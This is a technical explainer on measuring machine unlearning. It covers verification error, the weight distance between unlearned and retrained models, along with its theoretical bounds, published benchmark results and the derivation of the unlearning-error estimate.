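# Weight-space distance, verification error and unlearning error as measures of machine unlearning

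## What is unlearning, and why compare a model's weights with those of a retrained one?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine learning model so that it becomes the model that training would have produced without some of the data. Cao and Yang named the task in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. A typical case is a patient who leaves a medical study and wants their record withdrawn. Deleting the record from a database is easy, but removing its effect from the model is harder, because training has spread that effect over a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can identify which ones hold it. To judge whether an unlearning method has worked, researchers often train a second model from scratch without the record and measure the distance between the two models' weights. The meaning of that distance depends on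 how training works.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. If we list a model's weights in a fixed order, we can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

Training looks for weights that give good outputs on a set of examples. A loss function turns the model's error on an example into one number, which grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss is a list as long as the list of weights. For each weight it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, draws a small group of examples called a batch, averages their gradients, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

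$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the batch's average gradient at those weights, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant that scales each step. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and a training run usually has many.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes two features of this procedure that make unlearning difficult. First, training is incremental. Each example's update changes the weights used to compute every later gradient, so subtracting that example's own updates does not undo its effect on the others. Second, training involves chance. A run starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Both depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so a different seed gives different weights from the same data.

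### Who wants data removed

The original model is trained on all the data. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set only. An unlearning method changes the original model's weights to produce an unlearned model.

Cao and Yang gave privacy, security and usability as reasons for unlearning. On privacy, they cited an attack on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. On security, an attacker can slip false examples into a malware detector's data, and the detector can't be trusted again until their effect is removed. On usability, they described a colleague whose friend borrowed a laptop from them and searched for a television show. News about the show kept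 arriving on the colleague's phone even after the colleague deleted the search record.

Later papers most often return to the case of withdrawn consent. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. By then scientists had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

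Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), inherited from EU law, entitles people to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". How far that right extends to a trained model is disputed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advised that an authority can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. It added that the authority may consider remedies such as retraining when it decides what is proportionate. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that developers of generative AI told the ICO that retraining to erase personal data would be impractical or not technically feasible, and proposed filtering the model's output instead. In October 2026,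 after examining ten large developers, the ICO took the position that technical complexity does not excuse non-compliance, according to *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* by the law firm Hunton.

Researchers also use "unlearning" more loosely, for example to mean making a language model unable to help with weapons. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make a similar distinction but call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Whichever term is used, comparing weights with those of a retrained model makes most sense for a specified forget set. A request to remove a behaviour rarely comes with a complete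 list of the training examples that produced it, so nobody knows what to leave out when retraining.

### Retraining as the reference

When a model is retrained from scratch without the forget set, the forget set has no influence on the new weights. The retrained model also shows how much an unlearned model should still know. If the forget set holds one ordinary photograph of a cat, a retrained model will probably still recognise the cat because it has learned from all the other cats, and the unlearned model should too. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that unlearning should remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A method that makes the model fail on every forgotten example may therefore move it away from the retrained model.

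Retraining can take too long to repeat each time a deletion request arrives. Ginart and colleagues noted in 2019 that large algorithms could take weeks to train. Cao and Yang worked with Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, which took over a day to retrain after the removal of a single polluted sample. Their method took less than a second. It works for learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a few sums. The system stores the sums, subtracts the removed example's contribution, and recomputes the model. No efficient version of this method exists for deep neural networks, because their gradients depend on all the earlier training steps and the order of those steps.

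Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining needed. They split the training data into shards, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote. A deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard held the deleted point, and saved checkpoints shorten that retraining. The method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast on SVHN, a set of house-number images. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut that drop to about 2 points. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), an account of a research competition, retraining all or part of the model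 is the only known way to achieve exact unlearning for models like neural networks, and the saving disappears if the forget set has members in every shard.

Most unlearning researchers therefore look for approximate methods, which adjust the original model's weights directly, using a fraction of the computation that retraining needs. They still use retraining as the standard of comparison, usually in experiments small enough to make it practical.

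### Exact unlearning, over weights and over outputs

Because training involves chance, "the model that training would have produced" is a whole family of possible models, some more probable than others. The formal definition takes this into account. Write $A(D)$ for the random outcome of training on a dataset $D$, and $U(A(D), F)$ for the outcome of an unlearning method applied to that model with forget set $F$. Unlearning is exact when

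$$U(A(D), F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

where $D \setminus F$ is the retain set and the sign in the middle means equality in distribution: any given collection of models is just as likely to contain the result of unlearning as the result of retraining. Ginart and colleagues defined deletion this way for a single data point, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) uses the same criterion for whole forget sets. The condition is on the procedure. It does not require an unlearned model to match any particular retrained model, just as two fair dice need not land on the same face.

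The definition leaves open what counts as "the model". *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021), the paper that named the verification error, distinguishes between the model as its weights and the model as the input-output function those weights compute. Retraining satisfies the definition on either reading, but an unlearning method can satisfy one and fail the other.

Unlearning that is exact over weights is also exact over outputs, because the same distribution of weights gives the same distribution of outputs. The reverse is not always true. For example, if a model multiplies its input by one positive weight and then by another, the weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) both multiply the input by 6. An unlearning method could retrain this model properly, then swap the two weights whenever the first is smaller than the second. The swap changes no outputs, so the unlearning is still exact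 over outputs, but the first weight is now never the smaller one, which ordinary retraining would not guarantee. Exactness over weights is therefore the stricter requirement, and it may be more than a person who wants their data forgotten has reason to care about.

For deep networks, even the weaker version is usually unachievable, so most researchers accept distributions that are close. Checking closeness directly would mean training many models on the retain set to see how the results vary. Researchers commonly measure the weights or outputs of individual models instead, which takes less compute.

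The usual measure of distance between two models' weights is the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to long lists of numbers. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (4, 1) differ by 3 and 4, so the distance between them is 5. Small differences add up. If two networks have a million weights each and every pair differs by 0.001, the distance between the networks is 1. The verification error is the ℓ2 distance between the weights of an unlearned model and those of a retrained model.

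A common test of a model's outputs is membership inference, an attack that predicts from the model's behaviour whether a given point was in its training data. The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. If it still identifies the forgotten point as a training example, that is evidence that the unlearning failed. Thudi, Deza and colleagues note that the test is imprecise, since the attack can also wrongly identify the point as a training example for a model retrained without it.

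### A model with one weight

A simple example of a model is the mean of its data. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is 4. Suppose someone asks for the 10 to be deleted. The retain set is then 1, 2 and 3, and the retrained model is its mean, 2. Exact unlearning takes little computation here with the method of stored sums, which keeps the total, 16, and the count, 4. Removing the 10 leaves a total of 6 and a count of 3, and dividing them gives 2.

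Suppose an approximate method returns 2.5 instead. With a single weight, the ℓ2 distance is the difference between the two values, so the method is off by 0.5. Because retraining has only one possible result here, all of that 0.5 is error, and a distance of 0 would mean perfect unlearning. The original model was off by 2, so the method has closed three quarters of the gap.

The same example gives two other distances that are easy to confuse with this one. The first, from the unlearned model back to the original, is 1.5. It measures how much the method changed the model, but not whether that was the right amount. A method that returned 1 would have moved twice as far, 3, and ended up worse, 1 away from the correct answer. The second is the distance from the original model to the retrained one, which can be zero. For example, the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, and it is still 2 after the 2 is removed,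 so the original model already equals the retrained one. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that something similar can happen with neural networks, where training without the forgotten point can reach almost the same weights as training with it. They concluded that the weights alone can never prove unlearning, and that a developer's claim has to rest on a procedure that outsiders can audit.

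The remaining distance is from one retrained model to another. For the mean it is 0, since the average of 1, 2 and 3 is always 2. With SGD it can be greater than 0, because the final weight depends on the order of the examples. Suppose the model is again a single weight, the loss on an example is half the squared difference between weight and example, and the learning rate is 0.5, so that each step moves the weight halfway to the current example. The weight starts at 0, and SGD makes one pass over the retain set. In the order 1, 2, 3 the weight goes to 0.5, then 1.25, then 2.125. In the order 3, 2, 1 it goes to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.375. Both are valid retrained models on the same data, but they are 0.75 apart. The unlearned model at 2.5 is 0.375 from the first and 1.125 from the second, so its score depends on which retraining run the tester uses.

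In this toy case, every order ends near 2 with more epochs and a shrinking learning rate, because the loss has a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different seeds generally lead to different ones however long training lasts, so there is no single retrained model to measure from. A distance of 0.5 between an unlearned and a retrained network could be a serious error if retrained networks typically lie 0.01 apart, but means little if they lie 50 apart.

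## What is verification error, and what does a small value imply?

With $w''$ for the weights of the unlearned model and $w'$ for those of the retrained model, the verification error is

$$v = \lVert w'' - w' \rVert_2$$

A value of 0 means that the two models have identical weights. The value has no upper limit, and the formula does not correct for the number of weights or their typical size.

### How researchers measure it

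In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues applied the measure to image classifiers and to DistilBERT, a small language model. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the full dataset for $N$ steps and save its weights.
2. Continue from there for $t$ more steps on a recorded sequence of batches. The result is the original model.
3. Return to the saved weights and repeat the sequence without its first batch. The result is the retrained model, with weights $w'$.
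4. Apply the unlearning method to the original model to remove that first batch. The result is the unlearned model, with weights $w''$.
5. Subtract $w'$ from $w''$ and take the ℓ2 norm of the difference.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same starting weights and batch order, so the missing batch is the only deliberate difference between the two runs. A new random start would add distance unrelated to forgetting.

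This shortcut makes the test easier than a real deletion. In most of the image experiments, the first $N$ steps cover ten epochs or more, so the saved model has already trained on every example in the batch that step 3 leaves out. The "retrained" model has still seen that data and has skipped only one update, so $v$ measures how well a method undoes that update. When a person asks for deletion, their record has usually been used in every epoch from the start.

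### Origin in DeltaGrad

Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020) had already compared weights in this way in *DeltaGrad*, and Thudi and colleagues credit them for it. Wu and colleagues wanted to retrain a model quickly after a small change to its data, and they needed to check that the result matched full retraining. Their algorithm stores the weights and the gradient from every step of the original training run. To delete some points, it repeats the run from the same starting weights. At most steps it computes new gradients only for the few deleted points and estimates the gradient of the whole dataset from the stored one, correcting for how far the weights have moved from those in the original run. Every few steps it computes the whole gradient exactly, which keeps the errors from building up.

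The DeltaGrad paper reports how far DeltaGrad's weights and the original model's weights each are from the retrained model's. The original model's distance is the baseline for doing nothing. Most of the tests used logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a penalty on large weights that gives the loss a single lowest point. After 100 deletions, one at a time, from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the original model was 0.005 from the retrained one and DeltaGrad's model was 0.00014 away, about 36 times closer. On RCV1, a text dataset, the distances were 0.0119 and 0.0000035, a ratio of about 3,400.

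The original model's distance from the retrained one, before any unlearning, matters as a baseline because raw distances are not comparable between datasets. On HIGGS, a set of simulated physics data, this distance was only 0.000025, which is smaller than DeltaGrad's distance from the retrained model on MNIST.

### Who reports it now

Researchers still use weight distance. In *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey*, Wang, Tian and colleagues list the ℓ2 norm first among the common ways to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) include it in a software framework for testing unlearning methods on image classifiers. They call it "layer-wise distance", but their formula adds up the squared differences over all layers and takes one square root. It does not divide by layer size or report layers separately, so it is the same measure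 as verification error.

Their demonstration used photographs of 105 celebrities. They removed one person at a time, for five people, and repeated everything with ten seeds. A model retrained without a person's photographs cannot name that person, so its accuracy on test photographs of them is 0%. A good unlearning method should match that. They tested a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a Vision Transformer (ViT) that had already been trained on other images.

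| Method | Distance, ResNet18 | Accuracy on forgotten people, ResNet18 | Distance, ViT | Accuracy on forgotten people, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (more training on the retain set) | 31.52 | 29.22% | 105.29 | 0.03% |
| Bad Teacher (imitating an incompetent model on the forget set) | 31.72 | 0.26% | 33.97 | 17.90% |
| UNSIR (damaging the model, then repairing it) | 32.25 | 89.44% | 39.38 | 35.52% |
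| Random Labels (training on the forget set with wrong labels) | 31.98 | 0.00% | 36.92 | 0.00% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (shrinking weights important to the forget set) | 31.55 | 1.97% | 63.38 | 0.00% |
| Loss-Free Selective Synaptic Dampening (a variant that needs no labels) | 31.56 | 0.00% | 86.77 | 0.00% |

On ResNet18, the distance barely differs between methods. All six methods have distances between 31.5 and 32.3, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.2 to 0.4, while their accuracy on the forgotten people ranges from 0% to 89%. Fine-tuning has the smallest distance but still identifies the forgotten person in 29% of photographs. The distances are probably so similar because two separate training runs from scratch already end about 30 apart, and the changes an unlearning method makes are small by comparison. The distance for the original model before unlearning would settle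 this, but Andreou and colleagues do not report it.

On the ViT, the distances vary but don't match how much each method forgets either. Bad Teacher ends closest to the retrained model but keeps 18% accuracy on the forgotten people, while fine-tuning ends three times as far away and keeps almost none. Part of fine-tuning's distance reflects damage to the model, since its accuracy on everyone else fell to 77%, against nearly 100% for the retrained model. Large distances did accompany badly damaged models when the researchers instead removed a random 0.1% of the photographs. For example, Loss-Free Selective Synaptic Dampening on the ViT ended at a distance of 232 from the retrained model, with 8% accuracy on the test set.

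The two architectures also show the effect of the lack of normalisation. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights and the ViT about 86 million, so a distance of 32 on ResNet18 is a typical difference of about 0.009 per weight, while a distance of 34 on the ViT is about 0.004. The scores are similar, but the typical weight moved more than twice as far in ResNet18.

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, use a measure that discards more information. They sort each model's weights into a histogram with the same bins, turn the counts into proportions to remove the effect of model size, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The histogram discards the position of every weight. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (5, 1) have identical histograms and a divergence of 0, though the ℓ2 distance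 between them is about 5.7. Vahedifar and colleagues say that a low value does not show that two models have the same parameters or behave the same way.

### From close weights to close distributions

Exact unlearning is a condition on distributions of models, whereas verification error compares only two individual models. Thudi and colleagues argue for using verification error by proving that, under certain assumptions, its average limits how far apart the two distributions can be.

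In their setting, training starts from fixed initial weights $w_0$ and runs for $m$ epochs, one example at a time, in an order $I$ chosen uniformly at random. For a given order, the run is deterministic except for small hardware rounding differences, so the final weights are $w_I + g$, where $g$ is random noise. Retraining without the point $x^*$ uses the same order with every occurrence of $x^*$ removed. The final weights are then $w_I - d_I + g$, where $d_I$ is the effect of the deleted point on that run.

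Let $P(w)$, $P'(w)$ and $P''(w)$ be the probability densities of the original, retrained and unlearned models. A density describes how concentrated the probability is around each setting of the weights. Lemma 1 is the bound before any unlearning:

$$|P(w) - P'(w)| \le L \cdot d$$

Here $d$ is the average length of $d_I$ over all orders, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the noise density, meaning the fastest rate at which its height changes per unit of distance. Corollary 1 adds the unlearning method. Suppose it changes the weights by $u_I$. What remains between the unlearned and the retrained model is $d_I + u_I$, and the length of that difference is the verification error for this order. If $v$ is its average over all orders, then

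$$|P''(w) - P'(w)| \le L \cdot v$$

The proof pairs each full order with its shortened version. Within a pair, the unlearned and retrained densities have the same shape but different centres. Shifting a density changes its value at any point by at most the length of the shift times its steepest slope. Each shortened order comes from the same number of full orders, so averaging over all pairs gives the result.

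How much this guarantees depends on the noise. For a model with one weight and bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the steepest slope of the density is about 24. An average $v$ of 0.01 then allows a gap of at most 0.24, which is a useful limit because the density peaks at about 4. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the steepest slope is about 242,000 and the same $v$ allows a gap of 2,420. The density never rises above 400, so the bound excludes nothing. With equal bell-shaped noise in every weight, the bound is informative only if $v$ is less than about 1.65 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single weight, however many weights the model has. Thudi and colleagues do not estimate $L$ for any network.

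Two densities can also be close at every point and still give very different probabilities. Suppose each is uniform with height 0.001 over an interval of length 1,000, and the two intervals don't overlap. The densities never differ by more than 0.001, but anyone who saw a model drawn from one of them could tell with certainty which one it came from. Drawing a conclusion about probabilities from the bound requires some limit on how widely the densities spread, and Corollary 1 doesn't provide one.

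Thudi and colleagues also offer a bound in the other direction, from close densities to a small $v$. Its proof replaces the average distance between paired models with the distance between the two average models, but these can differ. If unlearning overshoots by 1 on half the orders and undershoots by 1 on the other half, the average distance is 1 but the distance between the averages is 0.

### Which methods meet the assumptions

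The corollary requires unlearning updates to depend only on the initial weights $w_0$ and the data order $I$. Thudi and colleagues designed single-gradient unlearning to meet this condition by adding back the deleted point's gradient at $w_0$. But the formula in their measuring steps uses the gradient at the final weights.

The bound covers few other methods. Amnesiac unlearning records every update during training and later adds back the ones that involved the deleted point. Those updates depend on the intermediate weights, which vary from run to run even with the same $w_0$ and order. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover amnesiac unlearning, and that they don't know whether lowering $v$ for such a method brings the distributions closer. The same objection applies to DeltaGrad, which uses stored intermediate weights, and to all six methods in the table above, which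 start from the original model's final weights.

The remaining assumptions are fixed initial weights and a batch size of 1. Because the initial weights are fixed, the result does not cover a comparison with a model retrained from a new random start. With a batch size of 1, deleting a point removes a whole step, whereas in a batch of 32 the step still takes place with a slightly different average gradient. The experiments used batches of 32 to 128, and Thudi and colleagues leave extending the result to larger batches to future work.

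They also assume that the noise is the same whether or not the point is present, because deleting it removes only $m$ of the $mn$ steps, where $n$ is the number of examples. This is reasonable for one image among 50,000 but doubtful for a forget set that makes up a tenth of the data, and the proof covers only a single point. Finally, the noise must have a density with a finite slope. Bell-shaped noise does, but fully deterministic training, which engineers often prefer because they can reproduce it, has no noise, so the density collapses to spikes and $L$ is infinite.

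### From close weights to close outputs

For any fixed input, a neural network's output is a continuous function of its weights, so the unlearned model's output approaches the retrained model's as $v$ shrinks to 0. Thudi and colleagues add that, near any given setting of the weights, the output changes by at most a constant $K$ times the distance moved. For a finite set of inputs, one can use the largest of these constants, and the two models' outputs on every input in the set then differ by at most $K \cdot v$. Similar outputs do not imply a small $v$, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs.

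A small $v$ doesn't guarantee a small change in output, because $K$ may be very large, and nobody reports it alongside $v$. For example, a model that multiplies its input by ten weights in turn, each equal to 2, turns an input of 1 into 1,024. Raising one weight to 2.01 gives a $v$ of 0.01 and changes the output by about 5. If every weight is 0.5 instead, raising one by 0.01 gives the same $v$ but changes the output by about 0.00002, which is roughly 260,000 times less.

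The constant also holds only at small distances. DeltaGrad's logistic regression models were within 0.0001 of the retrained ones after deletions of up to 1% of the data, and their test accuracies agreed to within 0.01 percentage points. Continuity helps at distances this small, though accuracy over a whole test set is an insensitive check on the removal of a few points. An argument about what happens as $v$ approaches 0 is of little use at a distance of 30 or 100.

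### A test against membership inference

If a small verification error meant that a point had been unlearned, an attacker should find it harder to detect that the point was used in training. Thudi and colleagues tested this with the privacy risk score, an estimate of the probability that a point was in the training data. To calculate it, they trained a "shadow" model on half of the training set and recorded its losses on examples it had seen and examples it had not. They then scored the deleted point by comparing the unlearned model's loss on it with the shadow model's losses on the two groups.

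They built 27 triplets, each with an original, a retrained and an unlearned model, varying training length, batch size, learning rate and other settings. The models were ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. They unlearned with the amnesiac method because its inventors had evaluated it by membership inference. If the two measures agreed, models with a smaller verification error would also have a lower risk score, giving a positive correlation. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. With at most 27 points, neither is distinguishable from zero.

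This is evidence that the two measures can disagree, but not that either is wrong. Corollary 1 does not cover the amnesiac method, so the result does not contradict the proof. As with other membership inference tests, the risk score can be high even for a model retrained without the point, in which case a faithfully unlearned model should also score high. Comparing the unlearned model's score with the retrained model's would have been a fairer test.

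A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Single-gradient unlearning roughly halved the risk score of normally trained models. Thudi and colleagues also trained models with an added penalty that keeps the final weights closer to the initial ones. The penalty sharply reduced the verification error but had no consistent effect on the risk score.

### How small is small enough?

Thudi and colleagues can report how far $v$ has fallen from a baseline, but they say they cannot name a value at which a point counts as forgotten. They expect that value to depend on what the user wants unlearning to achieve. On DistilBERT, which they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, their penalty lowered $v$ from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at 92%. That is clearly an improvement, but a value of 0.57 does not show whether a trace of the deleted reviews remains.

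They also acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that anyone who can compute $v$ already has the retrained model and could use it instead of the unlearned one. This confines the measure to research, where a team can test a method on models small enough to retrain and hope that the result carries over to larger ones. To avoid retraining, the authors estimated $v$ from the original training run alone, with a formula they called the unlearning error.

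## How does the unlearning error avoid training a retrained model?

In principle, the final weights of an SGD run can be written as a formula in the initial weights, the learning rate and the sequence of batches, and unlearning a point means removing every part of the formula that contains it. Thudi and colleagues derived an approximate version, which consists of the initial weights plus two sums, called here the gradient sum and the curvature sum. Their unlearning method removes the point from the gradient sum, which takes one gradient computation. Removing it from the curvature sum would take a noticeable share of the original training run's computation, so they leave it in and use an estimate of that sum's size as the unlearning error.

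### Two steps of gradient descent

Number the batches from 0 and write $\nabla L_i(w)$ for the average gradient of batch $i$ at the weights $w$. The first two updates are

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta \nabla L_0(w_0)$$

$$w_2 = w_1 - \eta \nabla L_1(w_1)$$

Batch 0 appears explicitly in the first line. It also affects the second line, because it moved the weights to $w_1$, where the gradient of batch 1 is computed. To write this effect explicitly, we need to know how a gradient changes when the weights move.

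The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, contains that information. It has one row and one column for every weight, and the entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the rate at which the $p$-th component of the gradient changes as the $q$-th weight increases. Multiplying the Hessian by a small displacement of the weights gives roughly the change in the gradient over that displacement. For the one-weight model described earlier, whose loss is half the squared difference between weight and example, the gradient on an example $x$ is $w - x$. This gradient increases by 1 when $w$ increases by 1, so the Hessian is the single number 1. For a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, the Hessian has about 120 trillion entries, too many to write out in practice.

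Let $H_i$ be the Hessian of batch $i$ at the initial weights. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the Hessian as constant along the way, gives

$$\nabla L_1(w_1) \approx \nabla L_1(w_0) + H_1 (w_1 - w_0)$$

The displacement $w_1 - w_0$ is just $-\eta \nabla L_0(w_0)$. Write $\bar g_i$ for $\nabla L_i(w_0)$, the gradient that batch $i$ would have had if training had never moved. Then

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta (\bar g_0 + \bar g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 \bar g_0$$

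The last term is the effect of batch 0 on the gradient of batch 1.

Theorists of training often use this kind of approximation. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, apply it near a minimum of the loss, at the end of training. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so nearby it is about the Hessian times the displacement from the minimum. They cite experiments in which the loss around well-trained minima is close to quadratic, and the approximation is exact for a quadratic loss. This evidence does not cover Thudi's expansion, which starts from the initial weights, and a long run may move the weights far from there.

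### From two steps to many

Repeating the substitution for $t$ updates gives

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \bar g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

$$f(i) = -\eta H_i \Big( -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \bar g_j + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} f(j) \Big), \qquad f(0) = 0$$

The expression in large brackets approximates how far and in what direction the weights have moved before step $i$. Multiplying it by $H_i$ gives the resulting change in batch $i$'s gradient, and multiplying that by $-\eta$ gives the change in the weights. Each $f(i)$ contains all the earlier ones, so the later terms depend on every step before them.

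The one-weight model makes a good check because its loss is quadratic and the formula is exact. With a start at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and the examples 1, 2 and 3, the gradients at the initial weight are −1, −2 and −3. The gradient sum therefore moves the weight to 3, whatever the order. The curvature sum depends on the order:

| Order of examples | After the gradient sum | Curvature sum | Final weight |
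|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.875 | 2.125 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | −1.625 | 1.375 |

The final weights match those from running SGD directly. The curvature sum is larger in the second row because the 3 comes first. That step moves the weight a long way, and the two later steps move it part of the way back.

### Single-gradient unlearning

Every term of the gradient sum uses the same weights, $w_0$, so a deleted point $x^*$ contributes the same amount each time training uses it. With batches of size $b$ that amount is $\eta/b$ times the point's own gradient, since the update averages over the batch. Over $m$ epochs the point appears $m$ times. To undo all of this, we add it back to the final weights:

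$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla \ell(w_0, x^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the single point. With a learning rate of 0.01, 10 epochs and batches of 32, the multiplier is about 0.003. The method needs the deleted example and the initial weights but none of the retain set. Thudi and colleagues estimate that it takes one gradient computation, compared with about 100,000 steps in a typical training run.

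The update assumes that a batch still divides its gradients by $b$ after losing a member. A retraining run that divides by $b-1$ would give the remaining members slightly more weight. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, make the assumption explicit by keeping the ratio of learning rate to batch size the same in both runs.

The method ignores the curvature sum, so how well it works depends on the size of that sum. To delete the 3 from the one-weight model, it adds back 0.5 times −3, which lowers the weight by 1.5.

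| Order of examples | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model | Distance before unlearning | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.125 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.375 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 1.125 |

In the second order, unlearning triples the distance to the retrained model. The 3 moved the weight by 1.5 at the start, but each of the two later steps halved what was left of that move, so only 0.375 remained at the end. The method still subtracts the full 1.5. However, a learning rate of 0.5 is very large for this model. At 0.01, the later steps undo almost none of the move, and the method cuts the distance from 0.0297 to 0.0003 in the first order and from 0.0294 to 0.0006 in the second.

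The gradient at the final weights, which Thudi and colleagues used in their experiments, can be very different from the gradient in this derivation. Chang and Khanna make the common assumption that, in a network large enough to fit all its training data, each example's gradient is about zero at the end of training. Adding back the final gradient would then barely change the model.

### The cost of removing the curvature sum

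The largest terms of the curvature sum, for a small learning rate, are the ones with a factor of $\eta^2$:

$$\eta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \bar g_j$$

This is a sum of products $H_i \bar g_j$, one for each pair of an earlier batch $j$ and a later batch $i$, so it has $t(t-1)/2$ terms. Let $i^*$ be the first step whose batch contains the deleted point. That batch's Hessian appears in $i^*$ terms, one for each earlier batch, and its gradient appears in $t - 1 - i^*$ terms, one for each later batch, for a total of $t - 1$ terms.

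Each product is a Hessian-vector product, which software can compute without building the matrix by calculating the gradient, multiplying it by the vector, and differentiating the result. This takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so with a batch size of 1, the $t - 1$ products take about as much as the training run. For larger batches, Thudi and colleagues argue that only the deleted point's share of its batch matters, which reduces the computation to about $1/b$ of training for batch size $b$, or 3% when $b = 32$. The products take more computation if the point appears in more than one batch. Thudi and colleagues treat the products as too much computation for a deletion request and use only the gradient sum.

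Their figure of $1/b$ is a rough count. It is too low for products in which the point supplies the gradient, because the Hessian there belongs to a later batch and covers all $b$ of its examples. It is too high in that it counts each product separately, although all the Hessians and gradients in the $\eta^2$ terms use the same weights, $w_0$. A developer who had kept the batch order could add up the later Hessians and multiply them by the point's gradient in one pass over the data, then add up the earlier gradients in another pass. The whole calculation would take as much computing as a few epochs of training, which is a small part of a 200-epoch run but most of a 5-epoch run. It would still leave out the terms in $\eta^3$ and beyond.

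Qiao and colleagues account for the curvature with computation done in advance. They follow the gap between the original run and a retraining run that shares its starting weights and batch order. Each step multiplies the gap by about $I - \eta H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the batch's Hessian at the weights the original run has reached. A step whose batch includes the deleted point also adds $\eta/b$ times that point's gradient. Their Taylor expansion has to hold only over the gap between the two runs, which is usually much shorter than the distance from the initial weights. In the one-weight example with the order 3, 2, 1, the gap starts at 1.5 and halves twice, and subtracting the remaining 0.375 gives exactly the retrained model.

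The result for each training example is one vector with an entry for every model weight, which the developer adds to the weights when a deletion request arrives. Computing a vector takes about one Hessian-vector product per training step, and the developer must compute one for every example because nobody knows in advance which examples will have to be deleted. On a small network with 21,840 weights, trained on MNIST, the preparation took 534 seconds and the deletions took 0.027 seconds. With 30% of the data removed, the distance to the retrained model was 0.90. Storage limits the method for larger models, since the vectors for a ResNet18 trained on 50,000 images would take up about 2.2 terabytes. Removing the curvature terms may still take a lot of computation, but the developer can do it before a deletion request arrives.

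### The formula

The unlearning error comes from the $\eta^2$ terms in four steps.

1. Replace the sum of the first $i$ gradients by a typical value. If the gradients are spread evenly over the run, the first $i$ of them account for a share $i/t$ of the total movement. The paper writes this as $i(w_t - w_0)/t$.
2. Bound the length of each product. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If $\sigma_{1,i}$ is that value for $H_i$, then $H_i$ times a vector is at most $\sigma_{1,i}$ times as long as the vector.
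3. Add up the steps. The factor $i$ summed from 1 to $t-1$ is $t(t-1)/2$.
4. Replace the largest of the $\sigma_{1,i}$ by their average, $\sigma_{avg}$, because the bound with the maximum can be loose.

The result is

$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2}{t} \cdot \sigma_{avg} \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

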